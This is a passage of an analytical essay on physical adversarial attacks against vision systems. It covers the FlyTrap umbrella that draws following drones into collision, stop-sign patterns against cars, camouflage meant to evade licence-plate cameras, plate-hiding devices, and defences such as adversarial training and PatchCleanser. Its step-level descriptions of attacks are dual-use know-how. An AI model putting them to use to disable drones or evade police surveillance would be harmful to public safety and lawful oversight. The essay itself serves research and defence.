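SIB also has an appearing version. In the white-box test, it fooled the detector in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 87.6%. It still reached 64.2% when transferred to the six other detectors.

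The estimates are sensitive to t, the shortest view that will make a car store a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The number of moments is m = d/(v·t), where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign and v is its speed. The stationary test shows only that one second is enough. For a sign detectable over 30 metres at 25 mph, t = 1 second gives about 2.7 moments, and an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment works in 75% of approaches. If t is a twentieth of a second, there are about 54 moments and the same attack works in 0.3%. The figures in the table average over values of t from a twentieth of a second to one second, and over three speeds.

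Independence between moments is the other weak assumption, and the results from C2 count against it. C2 can store a sign after one second, so both successful patterns must have kept it from registering the stop sign throughout approaches of up to 22 seconds, three times out of three. If an approach had ten independent moments and the attack had a 90% chance of working at each, three successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the two patterns must have worked at nearly every moment. No combination of pattern and car produced both successes and failures, which is easier to explain if a given pattern either fools a given car's model consistently or hardly affects it.

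Memory can't be the only reason the attacks failed, since C1 has none and resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while both successful attacks were against a car that has it. Poor transfer to an unknown model must explain a large part of the failures. Map data probably played no role, because no map contains a sign newly put up on a roof. The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the prediction that appearing attacks are easier hasn't been tested on current products. Older evidence supports this prediction, since briefly projected images were enough to affect a Tesla and a Mobileye system.

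### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack on products, using an umbrella against camera drones that automatically follow a person. The error moves the drone instead of merely hiding something from it. Both police and stalkers use such drones, so the person under the umbrella may be evading the police or defending themselves.

The user of such a drone marks the person to follow. A tracking model then draws a box around that person in every new frame, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone follows. The attacker opens an umbrella, hides behind it and points it at the drone. A pattern printed on the umbrella makes the model draw a small box on part of it, and the drone flies closer to make the box grow.

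The stopping distance follows from the geometry of a simple camera. An object of size S at distance d has a size of f·S/d in the picture. Let d₀ be the drone's original distance, λ the umbrella's size divided by the person's, and r the size of the false box divided by the umbrella's. The drone stops approaching when the false box looks as large as the person did at first:

f·λS·r / d = f·S / d₀, and so d = λ·r·d₀

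If the umbrella is 0.6 times as tall as the person and the box covers half the umbrella's height, a drone that started at 12 metres will come to 0.6 × 0.5 × 12, or 3.6 metres. To draw the drone all the way in, the attacker needs a box that keeps shrinking relative to the umbrella as the drone approaches.

Xie and colleagues therefore compute the pattern over a series of simulated distances. For each one, the program renders the curved umbrella as the drone would see it and adjusts the pattern to shrink the box a little further, while keeping the model's confidence high so that the drone doesn't stop pursuing. The finished pattern consists of shapes nested inside one another. As the camera gets nearer, it resolves smaller and smaller shapes, and the box jumps to them. The computation also averages over small errors in aim and changes in colour and brightness.

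### Computed patterns and a printed photograph

As a baseline, the team used something a person with no technical skill could try, a small photograph of themselves printed on the umbrella, at whichever size worked best. They added each design digitally to drone videos and ran four tracking models on them: MixFormer, a transformer, and three versions of SiamRPN, a convolutional network. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box lay inside the umbrella, was small enough and had high enough confidence. Any single limit would be arbitrary, so the table gives the average over many.

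| Design on the umbrella | MixFormer | SiamRPN (AlexNet) | SiamRPN (ResNet) | SiamRPN (MobileNet) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the person | 46.3% | 37.2% | 24.9% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| Pattern computed without the series of distances | 42.0% | 17.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% | 33.9% |
| Pattern computed for a series of distances | 78.7% | 35.6% | 50.8% | 49.1% | 53.6% |

The simpler computed pattern did slightly worse than the photograph. The full method beat it by nearly 18 points on average, though not for the AlexNet version of SiamRPN.

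The advantage grew on videos from new places, to 61.8% against 27.3%. With new people as well, it was 34.0% against 12.6%, but this comparison puts the photograph at an unfair disadvantage because it tests one person's picture on somebody else, and an attacker who prints an umbrella knows whose picture to use. The figures for new places are closer to the attacker's real situation, and they are good evidence that computation helps when the attacker can inspect the tracker.

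That advantage largely disappears when a pattern is used against a different tracker from the one it was computed on. In that test, patterns computed for the series of distances scored 4.0% on average. The simpler patterns scored 13.1%, and the best of them, computed on MixFormer, reached 18.2%. This pattern happens to look like a standing person. The cascade that draws a drone all the way in appears to depend on details of one model, while a human shape is relevant to any model that has learned to follow people.

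### Closing the loop by hand

Xie and colleagues printed the umbrellas and tested them on a drone they had built, with the tracking model running on board. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, stopped when the box was as large as it had been at the start, and recorded the distance. The team had full knowledge of the model and tested each pattern from seven starting points between 6 and 12 metres away.

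Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every trial, but some trials began inside that range. Collisions, defined as approaches to within half a metre, are a more informative measure. Both patterns computed for the series of distances caused a collision in all seven trials, and the four simpler patterns never did, as the geometry predicts.

The trials closed the loop in one respect, since each movement changed the camera's next image. They left out most of what happens in flight, such as wind, overshooting, speed limits and any safety function that stops a drone short of an obstacle. A person carrying a drone will also keep following the tracker's error when a flight program might stop. The trials therefore show where the drone's rule for keeping its distance would take it if nothing else intervened.

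The researchers also tested whether three software checks that look for inconsistencies would detect the attack. They adjusted the pattern in advance for the first two.

| Check | Ordinary tracking | Plain umbrella | FlyTrap | FlyTrap adjusted to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard (shape and movement of the box) | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES (agreement with a person detector and body posture) | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

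The figures are the share of cases that raised an alarm. PercepGuard almost never raised an alarm for the adjusted pattern. VOGUES still did about half the time, but it raised one even more often for a plain umbrella, so an operator who relied on it would get many false alarms in rainy weather. The third check, VisionGuard, looks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's own movement. In a simulated flight, the attack evaded it at every alarm threshold the team tried, including some at which normal tracking set off the alarm. Adjusting the pattern to the first two checks lowered its success rate by at most about ten percentage points on any tracker, and on the AlexNet version of SiamRPN both adjusted patterns did better than the original.

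### Three drones from the shops

The tests on commercial drones used ten real flights per model. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away, while the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 have a factory setting of about 2 metres. The table gives the share of flights in which each drone came within the stated distance.

| Final distance | DJI Mini 4 Pro | DJI Neo | HoverAir X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 9 metres (net gun) | 60% | – | – |
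| Within 6 metres (attack on the sensors) | 30% | – | – |
| Within 0.5 metres (collision) | 0% | 60% | 80% |

The DJI controller's screen showed the tracking box tightening around a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 metres per second and descended. In one demonstration, the attacker then caught the drone with a net gun. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on the tracker's state, but they couldn't inspect the software.

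With only ten flights, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Still, the attack clearly works on finished products, and the product's whole control system responds to it.

It is less clear whether the pattern had to be computed. The only umbrella that worked on any of the three drones carried a human-shaped pattern computed on MixFormer. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so hiding the body isn't enough. A pattern computed on a SiamRPN tracker, with a similar distribution of colour intensities, also failed. These controls show that the design on the umbrella matters, but the team reports no flights that tested a commercial drone against an umbrella printed with an ordinary photograph of a person. Such a photograph might have worked as well, in which case the result would belong with the projected pedestrians and road signs, which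 fool a system by showing it a picture of something familiar.

### Why the cars resisted and the drones did not

Part of the difference arises because the headline result for the cars is an average over every combination, while the result for the drones comes from the best umbrella. Patterns computed on the SiamRPN trackers failed on the commercial drones too. In both studies, most patterns did not transfer and a few did.

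The drones are also easier targets because an early error makes later ones more likely. A following drone's tracker searches for the person near the last box, so a box that has settled on the umbrella tends to stay there. The false box also brings the camera closer, which gives it a sharper view of the pattern. In three of the cars, by contrast, a single correct detection overrides any number of misses, so the pattern has to fool the model throughout the approach. The umbrella's owner can also keep aiming it at the drone, whereas a sticker on a sign has to work from every position the car takes along the road.

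If this explanation is right, whether an attack on a driving system succeeds should depend on whether its effect lasts. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues tested this in *Dynamic Deception* (2026), using the CARLA simulator with a complete driving program controlling the car. They used YOLOv5 as a surrogate to compute a stop-sign pattern disguised as a red camellia, then printed it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. This is an appearing attack, meant to make the car stop where there is no sign.

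When the flower was on a signpost, the car stopped much as it would for a real stop sign. When one pedestrian wore it on a T-shirt, the flower was too small and the car didn't stop in any of ten runs. The team then split the flower between two pedestrians, one slightly behind the other, so that the halves joined up from the camera's position. The car never stopped when the pair stood still, but it came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs when they walked along the pavement at about the car's speed, which kept them in view.

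The comparison between standing and walking supports the explanation well, since the pattern and its size were the same and only the time in view changed. *Dynamic Deception* also describes an earlier experiment in which a second drone carried a patch and moved with the victim drone, which then followed the patch instead of a person. But the result for the standing pedestrians conflicts with the formula for appearing attacks. A car that stores every sign it detects, however briefly, should have stopped for them at least occasionally, because the single-pedestrian tests had already biased the perception model towards stop signs. This driving program evidently has to detect a sign for some time before it responds, which protects it against brief false signs and would presumably make it easier to hide a real one. Memory of the kind found in C2, C3 and C4 has the opposite effect, so one can't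 predict how hard an attack will be from its type alone.

Small research vehicles are at the other extreme. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a network predicts a point on the road from each camera frame, and a proportional rule converts the point's position into a steering angle. The paper describes no tracker or memory between them, only limits on the size of the commands and how quickly they can change. Projected lane lines and altered camera images both produced large steering errors. Most of the attacks ran in software on a vehicle the attacker had already broken into, so they reveal little about what an outsider could do. The results still fit the pattern, because the model's errors passed directly into steering with almost nothing in between.

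These tests show that an attacker can't rely on laboratory success rates to choose a pattern that will work on a product. For the drones, the pattern that transferred best between research models was also the one that worked on products. For the cars, the attack with the best published transfer rate failed every time, while the one with the worst rate worked perfectly on one sign and one car. An attacker who can buy the product can test which patterns work on it. Judging by these 30 combinations, an attacker with only one chance against an unfamiliar car would probably fail to hide a sign from it.

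## What attackers outside the laboratory have done

A soldier hiding a truck from a drone, or a driver trying to pass a police camera without being recorded, usually can't inspect the recognition model and may not get a second attempt. Since 2023, such people have used paint, old tyres, traffic cones and a sign on a pole. A few have printed computed patterns on clothes and on a car. The public record documents their methods fairly well but seldom shows whether they worked.

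### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Photographs that appeared in 2026 show Russian military trucks painted with black and white stripes. The broadcaster RFE/RL linked the paint to a Ukrainian drone campaign against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The drones used include the American-made Hornet. Its operator picks a target, which software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack by itself.

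The stripes make a truck easier for people to see, so experts assume the Russians are trying to fool software. According to RFE/RL, the obvious cues for a detector of Russian vehicles would be forest-green paint and the letter Z. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, expects stripes to affect a detector trained on pictures without them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin likewise says the paint makes the trucks out-of-distribution inputs.

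De Cubber also says that the list of targets for military AI must stay narrow. A model trained on military buses shouldn't flag school buses, and civilians use the same roads as the trucks. A narrow list may help whoever paints the trucks, because a detector that rejects everything unlike a known military vehicle may also miss one in an unfamiliar colour scheme.

The photographs show the paint, but its purpose is an inference from its appearance and timing. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, came closest to confirming it. He told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but wouldn't discuss specifics. Neither he nor the experts gave hit rates for striped and plain trucks.

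Even Ukraine might struggle to measure the effect of the stripes. If drones destroy 20% of the plain trucks they encounter and 15% of the striped ones, telling these rates apart would take about 900 trucks of each kind, with the same 5% false-positive risk and 80% chance of detection as in the covering test described earlier. Both kinds would also have to travel on similar roads in similar weather. If painting a truck costs $200 and a loaded truck is worth $100,000, the paint pays for itself by lowering the chance of losing the truck by 0.2 percentage points. An army can therefore sensibly paint its trucks without knowing whether the paint works, so the spread of stripes is poor evidence that it does.

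The stripes could also increase the danger from drones flown by people. Most combat drones still have a human pilot, whom the markings would hardly fool, according to an Economist article that Infobae, an Argentine news site, carried in Spanish. If software finds the targets for one drone in five, the stripes help only if they lower the danger from each of those drones by more than four times as much as they raise the danger from each piloted one. The stripes will become more useful as software takes over more of the targeting.

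Humphreys doesn't expect any particular design to work for long. Ukraine's developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and make another retraining necessary. He doesn't say whether retraining would take days or months. The Economist article also calls the advantage temporary, because striped trucks will enter the training data once there are enough of them. A recent photograph in RFE/RL's report shows a truck with black and white swirls, which may be a response to retraining or just the work of a different painter.

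### What a human check can catch

Brave1's spokesman said that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human", although AI may help with parts of the process. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can identify and strike targets by itself. Both claims could be right, since an army may forbid something its drones can do, but RFE/RL does not independently confirm either.

Stripes could protect a truck even if a person approves every strike, because an operator can't approve an attack on a truck that the software never flagged and nobody else noticed. Human approval protects better against decoys, which the operator can reject on the screen. Once the operator has selected a truck, the stripes may stop helping it, because a bold pattern could be easier for the drone to follow from frame to frame.

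### Tyres on aircraft

Images from 2023 showed parked Russian military aircraft with tyres on their wings, which puzzled observers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of concealment from AI. She said many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. RFE/RL, which quotes her, adds that the trick could work against long-range missiles that autonomously search an airfield for aircraft.

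Moore's explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, because someone in her job could probably see test results. But in the remarks that RFE/RL quotes, she talks about models in general and doesn't name a weapon, give a detection rate or mention a missile that missed. The tyres may also have had another purpose, such as absorbing some of the blast from a small drone.

Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, apparently to draw missiles towards empty concrete. Some of its drones now have dazzle patterns too, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptor drones, according to the Economist article. Russia is therefore trying both hiding and appearing attacks. Neither report suggests that anyone computed a pattern, so these cases fit the third view, but they do little to prove it without a measured effect.

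### Cones and a cardboard box

The effect is much better documented for the traffic cones that protesters put on robotaxis in San Francisco. In July 2023, the local group Safe Street Rebel published videos of people placing cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing until someone removed the cone. The group opposed the companies' plans to expand their paid services, on which California regulators were about to vote. Waymo called the practice vandalism.

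The videos show that the method worked, but they don't show how often it failed or whether the cars misrecognised anything. A car that detects an object on its bonnet and refuses to move may be doing what its designers intended. The protesters exploited this safe stop, as did the researchers who halted a self-driving vehicle with a false lidar wall.

The best-known military example is an exercise that the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detector to recognise people by having it observe a group of US Marines walking about. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the device without being detected, and all eight reached it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one covered himself with branches and walked like a fir tree.

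This fits the third view closely. The Marines had spent a week with the system and knew it had been trained on pictures of them walking, so they moved in other ways. However, Scharre got the story from a DARPA official, Phil Root, and it isn't a published test. It includes no figure for how often the detector caught Marines who walked normally under the same conditions. Six days of pictures of one group is also a very small training set, so the exercise is weak evidence about a detector trained on millions of images.

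### Patterned clothes and a wrapped Toyota

People who object to surveillance have brought computed patterns to the street. Many of them object to Flock Safety in particular, whose roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles for American police. According to company material cited in Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, the cameras are in more than 5,000 communities. The software records a vehicle's number plate, make, model, colour, damage and other visible features.

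Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, started the noRecognition project after worrying that cameras might identify him at a protest. His program generates a pattern, tests it on detection software, changes it if the software still finds the object, and repeats the process. Most of the work was still in simulation in June, when Wilmore (2026) reported on the project in *No Recognition*. Swearingen said extra computing power had cut the expected running time from seven years to three months.

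According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, the project's published scores come from white-box tests in which a program simulated both the printing and the filming of the clothing, with full access to the models' weights. In the project's best result against a detector extracted from an installed camera, the detector missed the person in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%. The project reached 90% against the public detector YOLOv5. Although simulated, the first result is informative because it involves a model in actual use, but that model still found the person in the other 92 trials.

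TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* relays Swearingen's claim that his program has produced patterns that defeat all 11 detection algorithms he tested. According to Centrum.cz, no single pattern defeats all 11. Both statements can be true if different patterns work on different algorithms, but a pedestrian wearing one pattern could still be detected by a camera whose algorithm it doesn't defeat.

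The tested models may not be relevant to cars. *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hamradio.my blog post of doubtful reliability, lists five models that detect people, four that detect faces and two that recognise faces, but none specifically for vehicles or plates. A pattern could still be tested on general detectors such as YOLOv5, which can usually find cars too. But if the list is correct, the headline scores apply to people in printed clothes and can't predict how well a car wrap would work.

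The first public test on a deployed camera took place on 7 August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and Donut Media, a producer of car videos, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), the camera recorded the vehicle but reportedly didn't classify it as a car. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, a technology news site.

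That claim is too strong for one test on one camera. Donut Media hadn't yet released its video when the first reports appeared, and Assodigitale notes that the camera's alert logs weren't public. Even with the logs, a missing alert would prove little, because a plate reader doesn't have to raise one for every car. The searchable database would be more informative, since a car that the software fails to detect shouldn't appear there.

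The reports don't mention anyone driving an ordinary Yaris, or one with a scrambled version of the pattern, past the same camera. Without these controls, nobody can tell whether the computed pattern, the bright vinyl or an ordinary miss was responsible.

Swearingen's patterns cover the bodywork but leave the number plate clear because, as the security writer Cluley explains, obscuring a plate is illegal. Hiding the vehicle also protects the plate from software that looks for plates only after finding a vehicle, but software that searches for plates separately can still identify the car. When the wrap fails, it may even make the car easier to identify, because few other cars in the city will match its description.

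Swearingen benefits from a favourable result because he sells printed clothing through a crowdfunding campaign, which had raised more than $40,000 by the time of Centrum.cz's report. His results may still be right, but his financial interest is a reason to want to see the logs.

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed shirts meant to draw a detector's attention to their pattern and lower its confidence in detecting the wearer. 404 Media's *This Digital Camouflage Shirt Confuses AI Powered Surveillance Cameras* traces the project to cameras outside the Kottbusser Tor underground station, the first in Berlin that police run with object recognition. Dorn (2026), in *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*, says that Weckert tested the shirts in real settings, but gives no figures. Weckert calls them an art project and "not a security product".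 Assodigitale also describes CV Dazzle, a set of make-up and hair designs created in 2010 to defeat face detection. Its creator, Adam Harvey, now warns that those looks no longer work.

### Cheaper ways past a number-plate camera

Drivers and protesters have also tried methods that need no model. Brady O'Rourke, a resident of Crystal, Minnesota, walks to a Flock camera a few times a week and blocks its view with a yellow sign on the end of a roof rake (Anderson, 2026, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*). This works whatever model the camera uses, but only while he holds the sign there.

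Other cheap methods often work poorly. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* describes a $13.99 reflective spray that some drivers believe will make a plate unreadable at night, though the manufacturer sells it to make objects easier to see in the dark. In New York, a driver spent $56 on two anti-camera stickers and got a ticket anyway after police found the film on his plate. The seller conceded that some modern cameras may still pick up plate details, and that headlights, streetlights or sunlight could weaken the effect. Gilmer and colleagues had offered reflective spray as an example of an attack easier than a computed pattern. It is easier, but these accounts give little reason to think it dependable.

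Jalopnik's *YouTuber Invents Device That Hides License Plates From Flock Cameras* describes a more elaborate device, which covers the plate with glass that turns opaque when its power shuts off. A small computer compares the car's GPS position with a list of known cameras and cuts the power only as the car passes one. The inventor, Studio Hotrods, isn't selling it, and plate covers are illegal in the state where the test car is registered. The device depends on a complete list of cameras, but it doesn't have to be designed for a particular network or viewing angle.

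The journalist Benn Jordan has shown a subtler approach, a clear sticker that disrupts software trying to read the plate but leaves it legible to people. Carscoops suggests that police directly behind the car probably wouldn't notice it. Such a sticker is more useful than mud or a roof rake to someone who must deceive a machine without attracting a person's attention. The practical case for computed patterns is strongest in this situation, although Jordan's demonstration provides little evidence of how often his sticker works on cameras in use.

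### Incident collections

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public collection of ways to attack AI systems, with case studies. The case studies include both real crimes and exercises, so their number doesn't measure how often criminals attack. In one of the crimes, fraudsters in China defeated a tax service's face recognition and issued false invoices worth about $77 million. They replaced the picture from a phone's camera with manipulated video, rather than placing a pattern in front of the camera. In another case, a MITRE team used a physical pattern against a commercial face identification service as a test.

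For their 2023 paper, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. None of the reports on trucks, aircraft, robotaxis and surveillance cameras links a confirmed injury or combat loss to a computed pattern. In 2019, an unnamed American security official called it "very likely" that terrorists or a rogue state would use some such technique in an attack, according to Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm*. The forecast had no deadline, so seven years without a confirmed case weaken it but can't refute it.

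### How much silence proves

The lack of reports is informative only if attacks would usually become public. Suppose N attacks succeed, the victim recognises each as an attack with probability d, and a recognised attack becomes public with probability r. If the cases are independent, the chance that the public hears of none is

(1 − d·r)ᴺ

If both probabilities are 10%, each attack has a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is then 37% after 100 attacks, 5% after 300 and about 0.004% after 1,000. With these invented figures, a lack of public cases would be strong evidence against a thousand successful attacks but very weak evidence against a few dozen.

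The probabilities differ greatly between cases. A robotaxi with a cone on its bonnet blocks the street in front of people with phones, so d and r are both close to one. A successful hiding attack on a number-plate camera leaves no entry in the database, and the operator has no list of missed cars to check. A sensor in the road could count 10,000 cars where the camera recorded 9,800, but someone would still have to look through the footage for the other 200, most of which would probably be ordinary misses.

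The public record is therefore biased towards crude, conspicuous methods. Anyone can photograph zebra stripes, but a computed pattern that resembles normal camouflage or a normal scarf might attract no attention, which is Swearingen's aim for his clothing. The many news reports of paint and cones are decent evidence that people use them, but weaker evidence that people use nothing else.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell which attacks have succeeded and which have failed. Fast Company Middle East reports that noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns offline so that camera operators can't train their systems on them. This is a sensible precaution, but it also keeps independent researchers from testing the patterns. Ukraine has good reason not to reveal whether painted stripes have saved any Russian trucks, because confirming that they work would encourage Russia to paint more, while revealing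 that they don't could lead Russia to abandon an ineffective method.

Injuries should be easier to trace than missed cars. If a civilian vehicle ran a stop sign and hurt someone, investigators would probably examine both the sign and the vehicle's recordings, so the absence of any known case is fairly good evidence that such injuries are rare. A combat loss is harder to trace. If a patterned drone got past an interceptor and destroyed a fuel depot, investigators would need the interceptor's images and a comparison with plain drones to show that the paint was responsible, and the army holding the images would be unlikely to publish them.

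## Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can counter a known pattern by training a camera's recognition system on pictures of it. New patterns are a bigger problem. A defence may ensure that no pattern of a certain kind works, or it may only make working patterns harder to find. A few defences achieve the first, but only for limited changes to an image. Most others have worked only until an attacker took them into account.

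### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no value of δ larger than ε

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. One training step runs like this:

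1. The program takes a batch of labelled pictures and shifts each one to a random point within the limit ε.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and changes the pictures for, say, ten steps, each time in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It computes the loss on the altered pictures, using their original, correct labels.
4. It keeps the pictures fixed and moves every weight a small distance against its slope.

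Adversarial training needs a new attack for each batch because the weights have changed since the last one. With ten attack steps, it makes eleven backward passes per batch, where ordinary training makes one.

A small linear example shows what this does to a model. Suppose the model's score is the sum of one strong feature with a value of 0.5 and 100 faint features with a value of 0.05 each, all with a weight of 1, and a positive score means the correct label. An unaltered picture scores 0.5 + 100 × 0.05, or 5.5. An attacker who can lower every value by 0.1 reduces the score to 0.4 − 100 × 0.05, or −4.6, and the model gets the picture wrong. On the altered picture, the strong feature still points to the correct label but the faint ones point the wrong way, so training raises the strong feature's weight and lowers the others towards zero. A model that uses only the strong feature scores 0.5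 without an attack and 0.4 with one, so it is right both times, but it no longer uses evidence that would help with ordinary pictures in which the strong feature is unclear.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, measures robust accuracy with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. In April 2026, its top model for CIFAR-10, published in 2024, had 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. It needed 300 million additional synthetic training images. An adversarially trained model from 2018 had 87.14% ordinary accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best entry had 75.22% ordinary accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

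The leaderboard makes the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures look small, because its undefended comparison model scores 94.78%, about one point above the best defended model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with stronger undefended models. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.50%, so the top defended model makes more than twelve times as many errors. For ImageNet, Bunzel matched 30 defended models with undefended ones of the same design. The defended models averaged 73.12% on ordinary pictures, 8.52 points below the undefended ones, and 46.69% under attacks of up to 4/255.

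These averages fit the earlier calculation of when protection pays for itself. If all errors cost the same, the defended model is worth using when the share of attacked inputs, p, satisfies

46.69 × p > 8.52 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to exceed about 15%. Few businesses would face so many attacks.

Adversarial training has reduced the weakness, but only for changes of the size used in training. A sticker changes the pixels it covers by far more than 8/255, so the leaderboard's percentages don't apply to printed patterns.

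### Masking a patch wherever it is

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the answer on a given test picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) achieves this for patches by covering parts of the picture. The proof holds against an attacker who knows everything about the defence and can put anything inside one square, anywhere in the picture, but the defender has to assume a maximum size for the square.

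A blank mask that covers the whole patch removes the attack, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is. PatchCleanser therefore uses overlapping masks, placed so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the pictures are 32 pixels wide, the patch is 5 pixels wide and the masks are 9. The 36 masks start at columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and at the same six rows. A patch that starts at column 13 fills columns 13 to 17, so the masks that start at column 10 and cover columns 10 to 18 span its full width.

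When the system receives a picture, it does the following:

1. It classifies the picture 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all 36 answers agree, it outputs that answer.
2. Otherwise it finds the most common answer. For each mask that gave a different one, it adds every other mask in turn and classifies the picture again.
3. If a mask's answer stays the same whichever second mask the system adds, the system outputs that answer. If no mask passes this test, it outputs the most common answer from the first round.

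To certify a test picture, the defender covers the unaltered version with each of the 36 single masks and each of the 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. If all 666 predictions match the correct label, no patch of the assumed size can change the system's output.

The proof relies on the fact that, wherever the attacker puts the patch, some mask, A, covers it. The attacked and unaltered pictures are identical once A is applied, so the classifier answers correctly, with or without a second mask. The 36 first-round answers therefore can't all agree on a wrong label. If another mask, B, leaves the patch visible and produces a wrong answer, adding A hides the patch and brings back the correct answer, so B's answer fails the second round. If the first-round majority is wrong, A passes the second round and the system outputs the correct label. If the majority is right, every wrong minority answer fails and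 the system falls back on the majority.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered test images, compared with only about 55% for earlier certified defences. It also certified that 62.1% of test images would be classified correctly whatever an attacker placed in a square covering 2% of the pixels. That figure is a lower bound on accuracy against every attack within those limits, including attacks not yet invented. Testing with a particular attack program gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further.

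The guarantee depends heavily on what the pictures show. Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of German road-sign pictures with a small network and 4.8% with a ResNet-50. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign can hide the digits, making 30, 50 and 80 look alike. The small network's error rate was about 3% with masks at the border and 50 to 59% with the four central masks. After the team trained both networks on masked pictures, the certified shares rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence, the ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked pictures was then 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for a normally trained network without a defence.

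They also added computed patches to the pictures digitally. The defended ResNet-50 labelled 85.7% of these correctly, but the attack program had targeted the classifier without its defence. An attacker who targeted the classifier and defence together could push the figure lower, though not below the certified 60.0%. With normal training, the defence lowered accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 74.6%.

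The guarantee is narrow. The patch in the ResNet-50 test was 20 pixels wide in a picture 128 pixels wide, equivalent to a sticker about 12 centimetres wide on a 76-centimetre stop sign that fills the picture. The proof above doesn't cover two stickers placed apart, such as the black and white ones on the 2017 stop sign, although Xiang and colleagues also analyse versions for several patches. A thin ring around the edge of a sign is harder to defend against, because a square mask large enough to cover it would also cover the whole sign. The defence also assumes a classifier that gives one label per picture, whereas a car first has to find the sign.

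Certification requires the correct label, so it applies to a labelled test set and can't show whether a car has read the sign ahead correctly. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence that can, after deployment, certify recovery for images that already contain a patch.

The defense also requires a lot of computation. A picture that raises no suspicion needs 36 classifications instead of one, or 1,080 a second for video at 30 frames a second, and a suspicious one can need up to 666. As *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains, using more masks takes more computation, and the assumed patch size determines how large they must be. Nine masks would also cover every position of the 5-pixel patch and need only 45 predictions to certify a picture, but each mask would have to be 14 pixels wide. It would hide 19% of the picture instead of 8%, so the classifier would make more mistakes.

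### Comparing frames and sensors

Other defences leave the model unchanged and look for signs that something is wrong with its input. One kind compares successive frames, since a real pedestrian doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second or abruptly change size. This works against attacks whose effect comes and goes, but it misses a pattern that hides a road sign in every frame, because the model's output stays consistent. Attackers can also design patterns to evade the check. After adjustment, the pattern on the umbrella that draws in drones triggered one such check in only 2.8% of cases.

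Comparing sensors helps if an attack on one leaves the others intact, but the system still needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose an attack hides an object from the camera 80% of the time and, independently, from the lidar 50% of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the object stays hidden in 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of cases. If the car brakes only when both report one, the object stays hidden in 90% of cases. The second rule is better against attacks that create false obstacles. With the same success rates against each sensor, such an attack would make the car brake in 40% of cases under the second rule and 90% under the first. The choice of rule therefore determines which kind of attack is easier.

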